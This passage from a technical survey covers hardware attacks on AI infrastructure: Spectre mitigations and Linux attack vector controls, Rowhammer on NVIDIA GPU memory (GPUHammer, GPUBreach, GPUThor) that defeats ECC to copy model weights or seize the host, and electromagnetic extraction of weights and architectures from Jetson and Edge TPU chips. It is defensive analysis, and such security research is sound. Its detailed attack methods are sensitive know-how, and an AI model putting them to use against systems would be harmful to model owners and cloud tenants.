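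If the protections slowed only CPU code, the gain should depend on how long each kernel runs. Suppose the runtime takes 10 microseconds to launch a kernel with the protections and 5 without them, and the program waits for each kernel to finish before launching the next.

| Time the kernel runs on the GPU | Total with protections | Total without | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 microseconds | 30 microseconds | 25 microseconds | 20% |
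| 200 microseconds | 210 microseconds | 205 microseconds | 2.4% |
| 2,000 microseconds | 2,010 microseconds | 2,005 microseconds | 0.25% |

Turning the mitigations off might noticeably speed up a small model serving one user, because it launches many short kernels. A large model serving many users at once runs longer kernels and should gain much less. A program that queues its kernels in advance may gain nothing, because the CPU prepares the next kernel while the GPU is still running the previous one.

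### Where the kernel's protection ends

Canonical's argument fails most obviously on a machine whose operating-system kernel lacks the protections or has them switched off. Canonical relies on the build warning to alert users whose kernel lacks them. But if the warning appears only when someone compiles the runtime, users who install the finished package will never see it. The warning also can't help if an administrator later switches off the protections to gain speed.

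NVIDIA's Linux driver similarly relies on the kernel's retpolines. If the kernel was built without them, the driver's own version of the retpoline thunk provides no protection against Spectre.

A second weakness arises when untrusted code runs in the same process as secret data. The kernel can protect its own memory and intervene when the processor switches between programs, but it does not control jumps within a program. Intel's *Runtime Speculative Side Channel Mitigations* therefore advises developers to protect all code that shares an address space with secret data, possibly including libraries. The Compute Runtime is such a library. If a company ran customers' plug-ins inside its model server's process, a plug-in might use the runtime's unprotected jumps to read another customer's prompt. Running each plug-in in a separate process would allow the kernel's protections to apply.

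Even between separate processes, Linux by default stops one user program from influencing another's indirect branches only if the second program requests this protection. Canonical's claim that the kernel has mitigated Spectre is therefore better supported for attacks on the kernel than for attacks on a neighbouring model server. A server that handles secrets on a shared machine should request the protection.

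### Choosing protections by boundary

Before version 6.17, Linux administrators who wanted to reduce the slowdown from processor vulnerability protections could either turn them all off at once or study each vulnerability and set its option separately. Version 6.17 added *attack vector controls*, which let administrators specify which boundaries an attacker might try to cross. The kernel then selects protections based on the processor and those boundaries.

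Linux kernel documentation's *Attack Vector Controls* defines five boundaries:

- *User to kernel*: a program reads the operating-system kernel's data.
- *User to user*: a program reads another program's data.
- *Guest to host*: a virtual machine reads data belonging to the hypervisor that runs it.
- *Guest to guest*: a virtual machine reads another virtual machine's data.
- *Cross-thread*: a program or virtual machine attacks whatever shares its processor core through simultaneous multithreading.

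Linux protects the first two boundaries by default, and also protects the two guest boundaries if the kernel can run virtual machines. It applies only those cross-thread protections that leave multithreading on. Administrators therefore get most of the protection without changing any settings, whereas owners of AMD GPUs have to turn on the isolation mode against LeftoverLocals themselves. When Linux developers discover another processor flaw, they assign it to the relevant boundaries, so administrators should not have to revise their settings.

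The boundaries partly depend on one another. The kernel keeps a map of all physical memory, so a program that can read the kernel's data may be able to reach another program's data through it. Complete protection between users therefore requires the user-to-kernel protections, and complete protection between virtual machines requires the guest-to-host ones. In *Document new attack vector controls*, Kaplan (2025) still argues for separating them because kernel developers control what runs inside the kernel and can make it safer over time, but they don't control users' programs. The risk to the kernel may therefore fall while the risk between users stays the same.

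The controls are also likely to bring large savings only on machines where the administrator can rule out almost every boundary. Linux keeps a protection as long as any selected boundary needs it, and eight of the 18 documented vulnerabilities affect all four user and guest boundaries, though no processor has all 18. Ruling out only the two guest boundaries completely removes just one protection, against a flaw called VMSCAPE. Some of the others may do less work.

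### A server with one trusted inference job

Suppose a company runs its own model on a server with no virtual machines, no other users and only software it trusts. Customers send prompts over the network as data, which does not normally run as a program. The administrator can therefore rule out all five boundaries, which has the same effect as the older setting `mitigations=off`.

The assumption behind this choice can become false even if no one changes the server's security settings. If the company lets the model write and run code for customers, each customer can effectively run programs on the server, and the company should turn the mitigations for the two user boundaries back on or run the code on another machine. The company faces the same decision if it runs a monitoring tool from an outside supplier or a downloaded model that comes with its own code.

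An intruder who exploits an ordinary software flaw would also find it easier to read the kernel's memory. This may matter little if the intruder already controls the model server, which can read the weights and prompts anyway, but it matters more if the intruder controls a less privileged program on the same machine.

Turning off all the mitigations also leaves some risk from attackers who only send requests. At the rate GATEBLEED reports over a network, one bit every 15 seconds, a 256-bit key would take about an hour to leak, and a model with 70 billion weights would take more than 500,000 years. A company that makes this choice should worry more about its keys than its weights, and could keep the keys on a separate machine.

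If the server has an Intel GPU and a recent Ubuntu package of the Compute Runtime, neither the kernel nor the runtime now protects against Spectre. That is reasonable while the server runs only one trusted job. If the company later opens the server to other users, restoring the kernel's defaults brings back the protection that Canonical assumes is there.

### A host with several customers' virtual machines

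A cloud company that rents out virtual machines has to assume that any customer may attack another customer or the host, so it needs to defend both guest boundaries. If only its own trusted programs run directly on the host, it could stop defending the two user boundaries, but that would completely remove only three of the 18 protections. Defending those boundaries anyway is probably wiser, since it would still limit an attacker who escaped from a virtual machine into an ordinary program on the host.

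By default, Linux only partly protects the boundary between threads on the same core. *L1TF*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, describes a flaw in some Intel processors that lets a malicious virtual machine read data from the core's smallest cache. That cache may hold another customer's data if their virtual machine is running on the same core. The developers did not enable the complete remedies by default because of their effect on performance.

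The operator can choose the setting `auto,nosmt`, which makes Linux turn off multithreading if the processor's flaws require it. Alternatively, *core scheduling* allows only mutually trusted programs to share a core. A customer who rents many cores can then keep using multithreading, but a machine with a single virtual processor may leave half of a core idle.

These settings take effect at boot and apply to the whole host, so the operator cannot lower the protection for one customer's model and keep it for another's. Customers can still choose the protections inside their own virtual machines, because each virtual machine runs its own kernel. A customer who runs a single trusted model can turn off that kernel's protections while the host's protections between customers stay in place. An operator with many servers could also run trusted internal jobs on separate hosts with fewer protections.

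### The cost for AI workloads

No one appears to have published measurements of how much the CPU protections slow AI inference or training. The kernel's documentation encourages administrators to turn off protections they do not need, but gives no figures.

The protections probably slow the arithmetic itself very little. Many of them act when a program calls the operating-system kernel or when the processor switches between programs, and both are infrequent during a long matrix multiplication. Suppose the protections add one microsecond to each kernel call. A model server that makes 1,000 calls per second on one core would lose 0.1% of that core's time, while one that makes 100,000 calls per second to handle network traffic and small files would lose 10%. If most of the computation runs on the GPU, even the second server might not generate tokens noticeably more slowly.

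Turning off multithreading could reduce performance more, especially on a host that sells each thread as a virtual processor. An operator can measure the effect by replaying the same requests under each setting and comparing tokens per second and the delay before the first token.

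## Rowhammer on GPU memory and error correction

Rowhammer is a fault attack that flips bits in memory. Unlike a Spectre attack, which leaks data through the traces of discarded work, it can break the barriers between programs. A flip in the tables that separate programs on a GPU can let one program read everything another keeps in GPU memory, including a model's weights. Researchers at the University of Toronto first flipped bits in an NVIDIA GPU's memory in 2025. A year later, they could do it often enough to defeat error correction, the defence that NVIDIA had recommended.

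### How reading one row changes another

Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge and arrange the bits in rows. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh every row, once every 32 milliseconds in GDDR6, the main memory of many graphics cards. Each access to a row also slightly disturbs the charge in the rows next to it. The next refresh normally restores the charge in time, but if a program accesses the same row thousands of times between two refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that the most sensitive bits on four NVIDIA cards flipped after about 12,000 to 16,000 accesses.

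The attacker never accesses the row being changed, so the usual checks on which memory a program may use do not stop the attack. Memory makers have therefore added a defence called *target row refresh*, which detects rows that are accessed unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a few rows at a time, so attackers evade it by accessing decoy rows as well.

### GPUHammer and NVIDIA's advice

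In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar were the first to get past this defence on a GPU. They report eight bit flips on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6, after hammering each tested bank (a separate section of the memory) for 30 hours. They found none on a laptop RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-centre GPU with HBM.

A single bit flip cut the accuracy of a neural network belonging to another user of the same GPU from 80% to 0.1%. One flip can do this much damage because, in a common 16-bit format for storing fractions, flipping the highest bit of the exponent multiplies a small weight by 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and can outweigh all the others.

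NVIDIA responded on 9 July 2025 with a notice, quoted in IUCC's *Nvidia warns its GPUs*, pointing out that the researchers had attacked a card with its error-correcting code (ECC) turned off. It advised customers to turn ECC on. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, the advice covered workstation and data-centre products from seven lines, including the recent Hopper and Blackwell generations.

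On the A6000, ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 of the card's 48 gigabytes, and slows AI inference by up to 10%. Operators therefore have a reason to leave it off. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) found two cloud companies that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

### How ECC repairs one flip and misses three

ECC stores check bits alongside the data. Each check bit records whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and the GPU recounts whenever it reads the data. Because the groups overlap, the combination of failed checks identifies which bit has flipped, and the GPU flips it back.

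Suppose there are four data bits, A to D. Check 1 covers A, B and D, check 2 covers A, C and D, and check 3 covers B, C and D. A fourth check covers all the data bits and the first three checks.

| Bits that flip | Check 1 | Check 2 | Check 3 | Overall check | What the GPU does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails | Repairs A |
| A and B | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes | Reports an error it cannot repair |
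| A, B and check 1 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | "Repairs" D, which was correct |

With two flips, the overall check passes because the number of flips is even, but other checks fail and reveal the error. Three flips can cause the same checks to fail as one flip in D. The GPU then changes D, records a successful repair and returns three wrong data bits out of four to the program. Engineers call this *silent data corruption*.

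All eight bit flips in GPUHammer were single-bit errors, so ECC would have corrected them. Lin and colleagues inferred from later tests that NVIDIA's GDDR6 cards store eight check bits for every 16 bytes of data. This inference must be incomplete, because a code that corrects every single-bit error and detects every double-bit error needs nine check bits for that much data. NVIDIA has not disclosed the error-correcting code it uses.

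### Copying a model through altered page tables

GPUHammer could only damage a model, but GPUBreach can read one because it targets *page tables*, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory. Each program has its own page tables, which normally don't give it access to another program's data. NVIDIA GPUs store these tables in the GPU's own main memory, where Rowhammer can corrupt them.

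The attacker gets the driver to place one of his own page tables in a row that has a bit he can flip. The flip redirects one of his addresses to another of his page tables. He can then rewrite that table to read or change any part of the GPU's memory. Lin and colleagues searched an A6000 for about 21 hours and found 34 flips, nine of them in a suitable position. Once they had located such a flip, they could take over the memory in less than 20 seconds without special privileges.

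They used this access to copy the weights of language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from a running server. None of the side channels or leftover data in the earlier cases gave an attacker a whole model. A complete copy, about 16 gigabytes, took around a minute and a half. At that speed, copying 70 billion 16-bit weights would take about 13 minutes, compared with 4.2 years through the GH200's counters, although a model of that size would not fit on one A6000.

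The researchers used the copied weights only to identify the model. They calculated the average, spread and share of zeros for each layer and compared the results with those of four public models: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma. The comparison matched all eleven tested models to the correct family, with similarity scores of at least 0.97 out of 1. Four of the eleven were the reference models, so only seven matches tested the method. Mistral's models also scored 0.94 against Llama 2, which leaves little margin for distinguishing the two families.

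The researchers did not try to run a stolen copy, and left recovering a working model to future research. Recovery should not be very hard if the model is an adapted version of a public one, because the thief has the exact values and can look up how the layers fit together. A model with an unpublished architecture would take more work.

The researchers do not report reading any prompts or activations. The attacker can reach them in the same memory, but must read them before the program overwrites or frees them. In another test, the researchers tried to steal cryptographic keys that stayed in GPU memory for about 0.6 milliseconds, and recovered 44 keys in 1,000 attempts. A language model keeps intermediate results for the whole text while it writes a reply, so those should be easier to read in time.

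GPUBreach can also sabotage a model without altering its weights. The researchers changed one instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, which cut the accuracy of five image classifiers from 57–80% to about 0.1%. Running time changed by less than 7%. GPUBreach describes the attack as stealthy because a check of the stored weights would find nothing wrong, but anyone who looked at the classifiers' answers would notice immediately.

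### From the GPU to the host

A GPU's page tables can also point to the host computer's memory. An attacker who controls the page tables could therefore take over the whole machine unless the IOMMU blocks the access. With the IOMMU on, the GPU can reach only the memory that the host has assigned to it, including some of the NVIDIA driver's buffers.

GPUBreach gets around this limit through flaws in the driver, which runs inside the operating-system kernel. The driver used values in those buffers without checking them, because only the GPU's management hardware was supposed to write them. Lin and colleagues wrote false values there, which made the driver overwrite memory outside the buffers and gave them administrator rights on the host. They found dozens of places where the driver did not check such values. The attack worked with driver versions ranging from 545 to 580.

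In April, The Hacker News (2026) reported GPUBreach and two similar attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge. Like GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge alter GPU page tables to reach the host's memory, but they need the IOMMU to be off, which Lin and colleagues say is common on Ubuntu. GDDRHammer produced about 95 bit flips per bank on an A6000, compared with 2.2 for GeForge and 5.6 for GPUBreach. ECC stopped all three attacks.

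### GPUThor's flip rates with ECC off

Earlier attackers accessed the rows next to their target about as often as the decoy rows, so most of their accesses achieved nothing. GPUThor concentrates on the rows next to the target, which is harder on a GPU than on a CPU because the GPU merges some repeated requests for the same row into one access. Lin and colleagues found a way to keep the requests separate. They also found that target row refresh acts much less often than earlier researchers had assumed, which left more time for hammering. With both findings, GPUThor made 6.6 times as many useful accesses as GPUHammer.

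They ran both attacks on four NVIDIA Ampere workstation cards, spending 24 hours on each of four banks per card. The last two columns give the total time needed to find a usable bit flip and take over the machine.

| Card | Flips with GPUHammer | Flips with GPUThor | GPUThor flips per gigabyte | Takeover with GPUHammer | Takeover with GPUThor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,000 | 21.9 hours | 1.1 minutes |
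| A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 378,000 | 6.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,000 | 4.1 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 73,000 | 6.9 hours | 1.2 minutes |

The paper's headline figure of up to 23,500 times more flips compares GPUThor on the A5000 with the original GPUHammer results on the A6000. On the same card, the increase ranged from 143 times on the A5000 to 2,602 times on the A6000. The worst-affected card still came close to the 550,000 flips per gigabyte that researchers have reached on ordinary computer memory.

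With this many flips, some fell close together. Across the four cards, 387 blocks of 16 bytes contained two flips and two blocks contained three. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the blocks with two flips and both blocks with three. The researchers could not turn on ECC on the A5000, A4500 or A4000 because they rented those cards from a cloud company that did not allow it.

### What GPUThor did with ECC on

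The evidence against ECC comes from a single A6000 in the researchers' own laboratory. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack took over the host on all four cards despite ECC, but the paper shows this only for the A6000.

In four banks of that card, GPUThor caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one silent corruption. The detected errors occurred about once an hour. Each one stopped every program on the GPU and left it unusable until a reset, which can take about 20 minutes in a cloud data centre. An attacker who kept causing these errors could put the machine out of service for about 5.5 hours a day.

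An attacker can also use detected errors to take over the host. The GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting an error, and programs can still use the corrupted data during that time. If the data is a page table, the attacker can reach the host's memory and gain administrator rights in under a millisecond, and keeps those rights after the GPU stops. Of the 94 errors, 26 were in a suitable position. The time is too short for GPUBreach's attack on the driver, so this method works only when the IOMMU is off.

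The silent corruption was more dangerous because the GPU kept running. Lin and colleagues used it to take over the host with both ECC and the IOMMU on. They needed about four days to find suitable errors and less than two minutes for the final attack. They assumed that nobody else was using the GPU, which made it easier to predict where the driver would place page tables. The attack would probably fail more often on a busy shared card.

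A single silent corruption is too little evidence to estimate reliably how long an attacker would need on another card. If one occurred for every four days of hammering, as it did here, and 28% were in a useful position, as with the detected errors, an attacker would need about two weeks on average. An attack on an A5000 would probably take less time, since that card produced far more double and triple flips with ECC off.

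ECC is therefore still worth turning on. On the A6000, it lengthened the attack from about a minute to days, and administrators can monitor the GPU's count of the errors it repairs. However, the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and it records a silent corruption as a successful repair.

The GPU also replaces a damaged row with a spare after each detected error, but it has only eight spares per bank. The researchers used up one bank's spares within 18 hours. NVIDIA's warranty treats such a card as defective, so a dishonest owner could use Rowhammer to get a free replacement.

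### Other cards and HBM

GPUThor produced no flips on any of the other GPUs that the researchers tested.

| Memory | GPUs tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Flips on all four |
| GDDR6 | Laptop RTX 3080, A10, L4, L40, Ada workstation cards | None |
| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 | None |
| HBM2 | A30 | None |
| HBM2e | A100 (in the GPUHammer study) | None |

These results do not prove that the other cards are safe. Target row refresh differs between memory chips, and an attack that gets past one version may fail against another. Results can also change quickly. On the A6000, they went from eight flips in 2025 to more than 57,000 a year later. Reports on the Ada generation, which followed Ampere, conflict. TechSpot wrote that an attack by researchers at UNC Chapel Hill and Georgia Tech gave access to the operating-system kernel on machines with Ampere or Ada GPUs,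 whereas GPUThor caused no flips on any Ada card.

The evidence on HBM matters most for large AI models, which generally run on accelerators that use this memory. None of the Toronto papers reports a flip in HBM, but their tests covered only two HBM cards, the A30 and the A100, which belong to the same generation as the vulnerable workstation cards. The papers include no Rowhammer tests of the newer HBM3 memory, which has additional error correction inside the memory chips. That correction hides single flips from an attacker, but Lin and colleagues expect it to remain vulnerable to several flips at once.

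Data-centre GPUs since the A100 can also limit the damage from a detected error by stopping only the program whose data is affected, which would make it harder for an attacker to crash other tenants' work. This would not help against silent corruption, which the GPU does not detect.

### Notices without a repair

The Toronto researchers reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA on 11 November 2025, and later to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Google paid them a bounty of $600. NVIDIA replied that it might update its July notice. The attack became public in April 2026, and its code is now available.

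NVIDIA received the GPUThor report on 29 April 2026 and asked for an embargo until 25 August. NVIDIA published a new notice on 21 August, and the paper came out on 25 August, 118 days after the report. The researchers plan to release the code on 15 November 2026, the first day of the conference where they will present the paper. Operators therefore have almost twelve weeks between learning the method and the release of a working program.

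Lin and colleagues mention a notice that NVIDIA was planning, but no CVE or patch. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for scientific research, warned its members that a driver update alone would not fully fix the problem. It told them to turn on ECC and the IOMMU, starting with shared machines that have GDDR6 cards. This advice is sound because an attacker would then need a rare triple bit flip to take over the host, but it does not remove the flaw.

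### Remaining defences

The IOMMU protects the host but not weights in the GPU's own memory. NVIDIA's driver could strengthen the host's protection by checking every value that the GPU can write. This software fix would work on cards already in use and would probably add little overhead, because the checks are simple.

A driver could also protect the weights by keeping page tables away from the rows that programs can hammer. This should stop a tenant from corrupting page tables to copy a neighbour's model, but it would not prevent the original GPUHammer attack, which damages the weights directly, or the crashes that GPUThor causes with ECC on. Lin and colleagues suggested this defence but did not build it or measure its overhead.

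Stopping the flips requires changes to the memory hardware. With *refresh management*, the GPU gives the memory extra time after heavy use to refresh rows at risk of flips. Some GDDR6X chips already have it, which may be why GPUThor failed on the RTX 4090. A newer design counts the accesses to every row, so decoys do not work against it. Neither is likely to help owners of existing Ampere cards.

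Refresh management also has a drawback for tenants who share a GPU, because the extra refreshes cause delays that other programs can measure. In 2025, Nazaraliyev and colleagues, who later attacked the GH200, used these delays to build a covert channel on NVIDIA GPUs. Refresh management is still worthwhile, because leaking a few bits is a much smaller problem than letting an attacker read the whole memory.

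Until such memory is common, a company with private weights on one of the vulnerable cards should not share the card with strangers. Exclusive use stops other users of the card from copying the weights, but it doesn't protect the machine from code the company runs itself. A malicious plug-in with ordinary rights and access to the GPU could use GPUThor to take over the host and then read the weights from disk. Untrusted code should run on a different machine, or at least without access to the GPU.

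## Electromagnetic measurement of edge chips

Keeping other people's code off a chip does not protect a model from an attacker who owns the device. Anyone who buys a camera or drone with a model inside can open the case and measure the processor's electromagnetic emissions with a probe, though this is unnecessary if the model file can be copied from the device's storage. Researchers have used such measurements to recover some weights from the GPU in NVIDIA's Jetson modules and the architecture of whole models from Google's Edge TPU. Both are *edge* chips, which run models inside a device instead of in a data centre. Nobody appears to have copied all the weights of a trained model of realistic size this way.

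### Guessing a weight and checking the guess

The usual method, *correlation power analysis*, works on electromagnetic emission as well as on power draw, because the same currents cause both.

A chip computes a layer's output as a running sum. It multiplies the first input by the first weight, stores the result, adds the product of the second input and second weight, and so on. The energy it uses to store each sum depends partly on the sum's bits. Attackers usually assume the energy rises either with the number of 1-bits or with the number of bits that change when the new sum overwrites the old one.

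The attacker runs the model on many known inputs and records the chip's electromagnetic emission during each run as a *trace*. He then guesses a value for the first weight, calculates the sum it would produce for each input, and counts the 1-bits in each sum. If the guess is right, the counts should rise and fall with the recorded signal. He tries every possible value and keeps the one whose counts correlate best with the traces. Once he knows the first weight, he can calculate the sums he needs to test guesses for the second.

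Suppose that the first weight is either 3 or 5.

| Input | Product with weight 3 | 1-bits | Product with weight 5 | 1-bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (binary 11) | 2 | 5 (binary 101) | 2 |
| 2 | 6 (binary 110) | 2 | 10 (binary 1010) | 2 |
| 3 | 9 (binary 1001) | 2 | 15 (binary 1111) | 4 |
| 5 | 15 (binary 1111) | 4 | 25 (binary 11001) | 3 |

Input 3 distinguishes weight 3 from weight 5, but inputs 1 and 2 do not, because both weights then give products with two 1-bits. The attacker also needs an input such as 5, because the prediction for weight 3 is the same for inputs 1, 2 and 3, and a correlation cannot be calculated from a constant prediction. If the true weight is 5 and the measurements contain no noise, the correlation with the signal across these four inputs is 1 for weight 5 and 0.17 for weight 3.

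Some pairs of weights can't be told apart from their products alone. Weight 6 gives the same number of 1-bits as weight 3 for every input, because doubling a binary number only adds a zero at the end. Adding the product to an earlier sum can distinguish them. If the running sum is already 1, an input of 1 raises it to 4 (one 1-bit) with weight 3 and to 7 (three 1-bits) with weight 6. The first weight has no earlier sum, so attackers may have to guess the first two weights together.

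An attacker who works through the intermediate sums can guess the weights one at a time, and an 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values. With only the final sum of nine such weights, the attacker would have to try about 5 × 10²¹ combinations.

### From simple processors to parallel chips

Batina and colleagues first applied this approach to neural networks in 2019 in *CSI NN*, a study of microcontrollers, the small processors inside household appliances. A microcontroller performs multiplications one after another, so each appears at a different time in the trace. According to *TPUXtract* by Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), *CSI NN* recovered the layers, activation functions and weights of simple networks, but failed to extract weights from a 32-bit microcontroller.

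Accelerators are harder targets because they perform many multiplications at once. In the simplest case, where the power draw of sixteen units varies by the same amount but independently, the correlation for the correct guess falls from 1 to 0.25 even without measurement noise. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (Brosch, Probst and colleagues, 2026) simulated units that share an input but have different weights. With more than sixteen units, the activity of the others almost completely hid the signal from any one unit. An attacker can partly compensate by collecting more traces or placing a small probe close to one part of the chip.

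### BarraCUDA: weights from a Jetson

*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to report extracting weights from a GPU by electromagnetic measurement. The researchers targeted two Jetson modules running TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for executing trained networks. NVIDIA does not publish TensorRT's source code, so they studied the compiled program to learn the order in which the GPU adds up the products of weights and inputs.

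The attacker first runs a network of the same architecture on an identical device that he controls. He changes one weight at a time to find when and where on the device each weight affects the signal. He then records the victim's device and applies correlation power analysis at those moments. He needs to know the architecture in advance. For networks with 8-bit weights, he also has to choose the inputs, because one instruction can combine four weights.

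The researchers attacked the first two layers of EfficientNet, an image classifier. The timing of GPU scheduling varies between runs, so they had to align the traces before analyzing them.

| Device and weights | Recording | Alignment | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano, 16-bit | 10 days | 1–2 days | 6 minutes per weight |
| Jetson Orin Nano, 8-bit | 1 day | 1 day | 5 minutes per weight |

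Processing sixteen images at a time lengthened recording and alignment on the Orin Nano to five days in total. Twenty million traces or fewer were enough for the 16-bit weights tested. At six minutes per weight, a network with 10 million weights would take about 114 years to analyse, or six weeks if the attacker could divide the work evenly among 1,000 graphics cards.

This calculation assumes that the attack would work equally well throughout the network, which BarraCUDA did not show. The weights were random rather than trained. Three of the BarraCUDA researchers later re-examined the experiment with others in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026). They explain that the original attack used the true values of all earlier weights when it guessed the next one, whereas a real attacker has only guesses, some of which are wrong.

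NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and recommended that users follow its guidelines on preventing physical access. Hardware vendors often do not promise to prevent physical attacks. NVIDIA's advice is reasonable for a robot in a locked factory, but a company that sells cameras cannot prevent its customers from handling them.

### Kraken: the GPU's matrix units, and a signal through glass

BarraCUDA attacked the GPU's general-purpose arithmetic units, but large models mostly use its matrix units, which NVIDIA calls *Tensor Cores*. In *Kraken*, Horvath and a partly different team extracted weights from the Tensor Cores of a Jetson Orin Nano and used some of the parallel activity to help the attack.

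A Tensor Core instruction multiplies the same weight by sixteen inputs at once. BarraCUDA predicted the effect of one of these multiplications and treated the others as noise. Kraken predicts the effects of all sixteen and adds them up, which describes the emission more accurately. The same weight is also used again later in the run as the network moves across the image, so the attacker can combine several moments of one trace.

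The researchers recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small two-layer network. They needed an average of 100,000 to 300,000 traces (the paper gives both figures), compared with millions for BarraCUDA. For one weight, combining three moments reduced the number of traces to about 10,000.

The attack required chosen inputs. Each result depended on four 8-bit weights, and setting three of the four inputs to zero left only 256 candidates. An attacker can do this in the first layer, which receives the image directly, but has much less control over later layers, whose inputs are the results of earlier ones.

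Kraken also describes recording the radio emission of a larger GPU, an RTX 4090, with an antenna up to a metre away, behind glass. The GPU was running Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. Each token the model generated appeared as a separate burst, so an observer could count the tokens in a reply.

The signal also depended on the weights, but the demonstration assumed that the attacker already knew seven of the eight weights that contribute to a result and had to find only the last, among 5,106 candidates. After 2 million traces, the correct value ranked first in one of the model's matrices, fifth in another and twelfth in a third. The traces came from 4,000 known inputs, each repeated 500 times, which an observer outside a window could hardly arrange. Without the seven known weights, the attacker might have to test about 18 trillion combinations for a single weight.

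The researchers consider the long-distance attack impractical for now. They expect metal shielding to stop it, though shielding offers little protection against someone who can open the device. They report no response from NVIDIA.

### TPUXtract: the architecture of a model on Google's Edge TPU

Kurian and colleagues showed how to recover the architecture of a model running on the Edge TPU, a low-power chip that Google sells on small computer boards under the name Coral. They recovered the *hyperparameters*, the settings that define each layer, such as its type, size and activation function, but not the weights.

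TPUXtract identifies a model's layers one at a time by comparing electromagnetic recordings. The attacker records the victim's model once, then runs up to 5,530 possible configurations of the first layer on the same type of chip, records each one, and keeps the best match. The attacker then adds the recovered layer to their own model and repeats the process for the next. Earlier attacks trained a classifier on known models and failed on unfamiliar architectures. TPUXtract avoids this problem because it makes its comparison recordings during the attack.

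The researchers tested 18 public models for recognising images, objects and body positions, and recovered 99.91% of the hyperparameters on average. The errors were small; in one model, they estimated 963 neurons for a layer that had 965. Recovering each layer took about three hours, so a model with 75 layers would take a little over nine days.

The accuracy figure does not cover the shortcuts that many modern networks use to carry results past several layers and rejoin them later. The researchers assumed that the attacker would guess these connections correctly. They could identify some of them by setting a layer's weights to zero, but doing this to a victim's model would require a further attack, which they did not carry out.

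The attacker also has to load his own models onto the device. On a board that allows this, he may well be able to copy the victim's model file too. TPUXtract would be more useful against a locked product if recordings from a separate development board matched those from the product closely enough.

The researchers disclosed the vulnerability to Google. They thank several Google employees for feedback, and a Google research programme helped fund the work, but they report no fix or formal reply. They suggest defences, including adding dummy operations and changing the order in which layers run, but did not test them.

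The chip's electromagnetic emissions can put users at risk as well as model owners. *Leaking at the Edge*, by Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, presents an attack on the Edge TPU that aims to recover the model's inputs. The paper notes that such devices often process medical images and biometric data.

### Why copying a model is harder than copying a key

Qaiss and colleagues examined how well correlation power analysis could work on a complete, trained network. They simulated an attacker who could measure, without noise, either the number of 1-bits in each sum or the number of bits that changed. The table shows how many traces the attacker needed to build a copy as accurate as the original. For comparison, it includes AES, a standard cipher, for which the attacker had to recover the exact key.

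| Target | Layers | Secret values | Traces needed without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | – | 16 key bytes | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image classifier | 8 | About 550,000 weights | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million weights | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million weights | More than 200,000 |

The number of traces needed depended more on the number of layers than on the number of weights. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 are almost the same size, but 200,000 traces were not enough for ResNet-18, and analysing that many cost over $5,000. For VGG-11, 500 traces were enough for an approximate copy of the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth.

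Rounding is one cause. A 16-bit floating-point number stores only about three decimal digits, so the gap between neighbouring numbers widens as they get larger. Around 0.1, the gap is about 0.00006, but between 8 and 16 it is about 0.0078. Suppose the running sum is 8, the input is 1 and the weight is 0.1. The chip rounds the new sum to 8.1016. About 128 different weights, from 0.098 to 0.105, would produce the same result, so measuring the sum cannot distinguish them. Other inputs give different sums for some of these weights. However, sums tend to grow as the chip adds more products, and for late positions in a long sum, neighbouring weights gave the same result for almost every input.

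The data also becomes less varied as it passes through the network. A classifier discards most of the differences between two pictures of a cat, and many layers replace every negative number with zero. Correlation power analysis needs varied inputs to distinguish candidate weights. If the input to a weight is always zero, the weight never affects the sum and cannot leak. Real images worked better than random ones because they produced more variety in the deeper layers. For VGG-11, the researchers also had to select the image position where the inputs to each weight varied most. Without this step, the attack failed even with 40,000 traces.

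These findings limit what we can conclude from BarraCUDA's use of random weights. When Qaiss and colleagues gave their small classifier random weights in the same range, from the fourth layer on the sums exceeded the largest number that 16 bits can store. The attack failed completely in the deeper layers, but it got much further with trained weights.

### Why an approximate copy is easier

The simulated attacker could not recover every weight of the small classifier exactly, even with 150,000 noise-free traces. But an attacker doesn't need the exact weights to make a working copy. A copy made from 5,000 traces identified images as accurately as the original, which was right 84.45% of the time.

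The rounding that makes a weight hard to recover also makes a wrong guess harmless, because if two candidates produce the same sums for nearly all inputs, the copy works equally well with either. Small errors also often disappear in later steps. When the researchers changed a weight by the smallest possible amount, more than 80% of the running sums were correct again after a few more additions. Replacing negative numbers with zero removes further errors, since it no longer matters how far below zero a sum was. Ciphers, by contrast, are designed so that one wrong bit in the key changes the entire output.

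Errors in a weight's sign can matter. When all the inputs to a weight are positive or zero, the attacker may be unable to tell the weight from its negative. In the small classifier, the copy had the wrong signs on the weights for one of the ten types of object and consistently misidentified that type. The attacker can detect such errors with a few labelled images and correct them.

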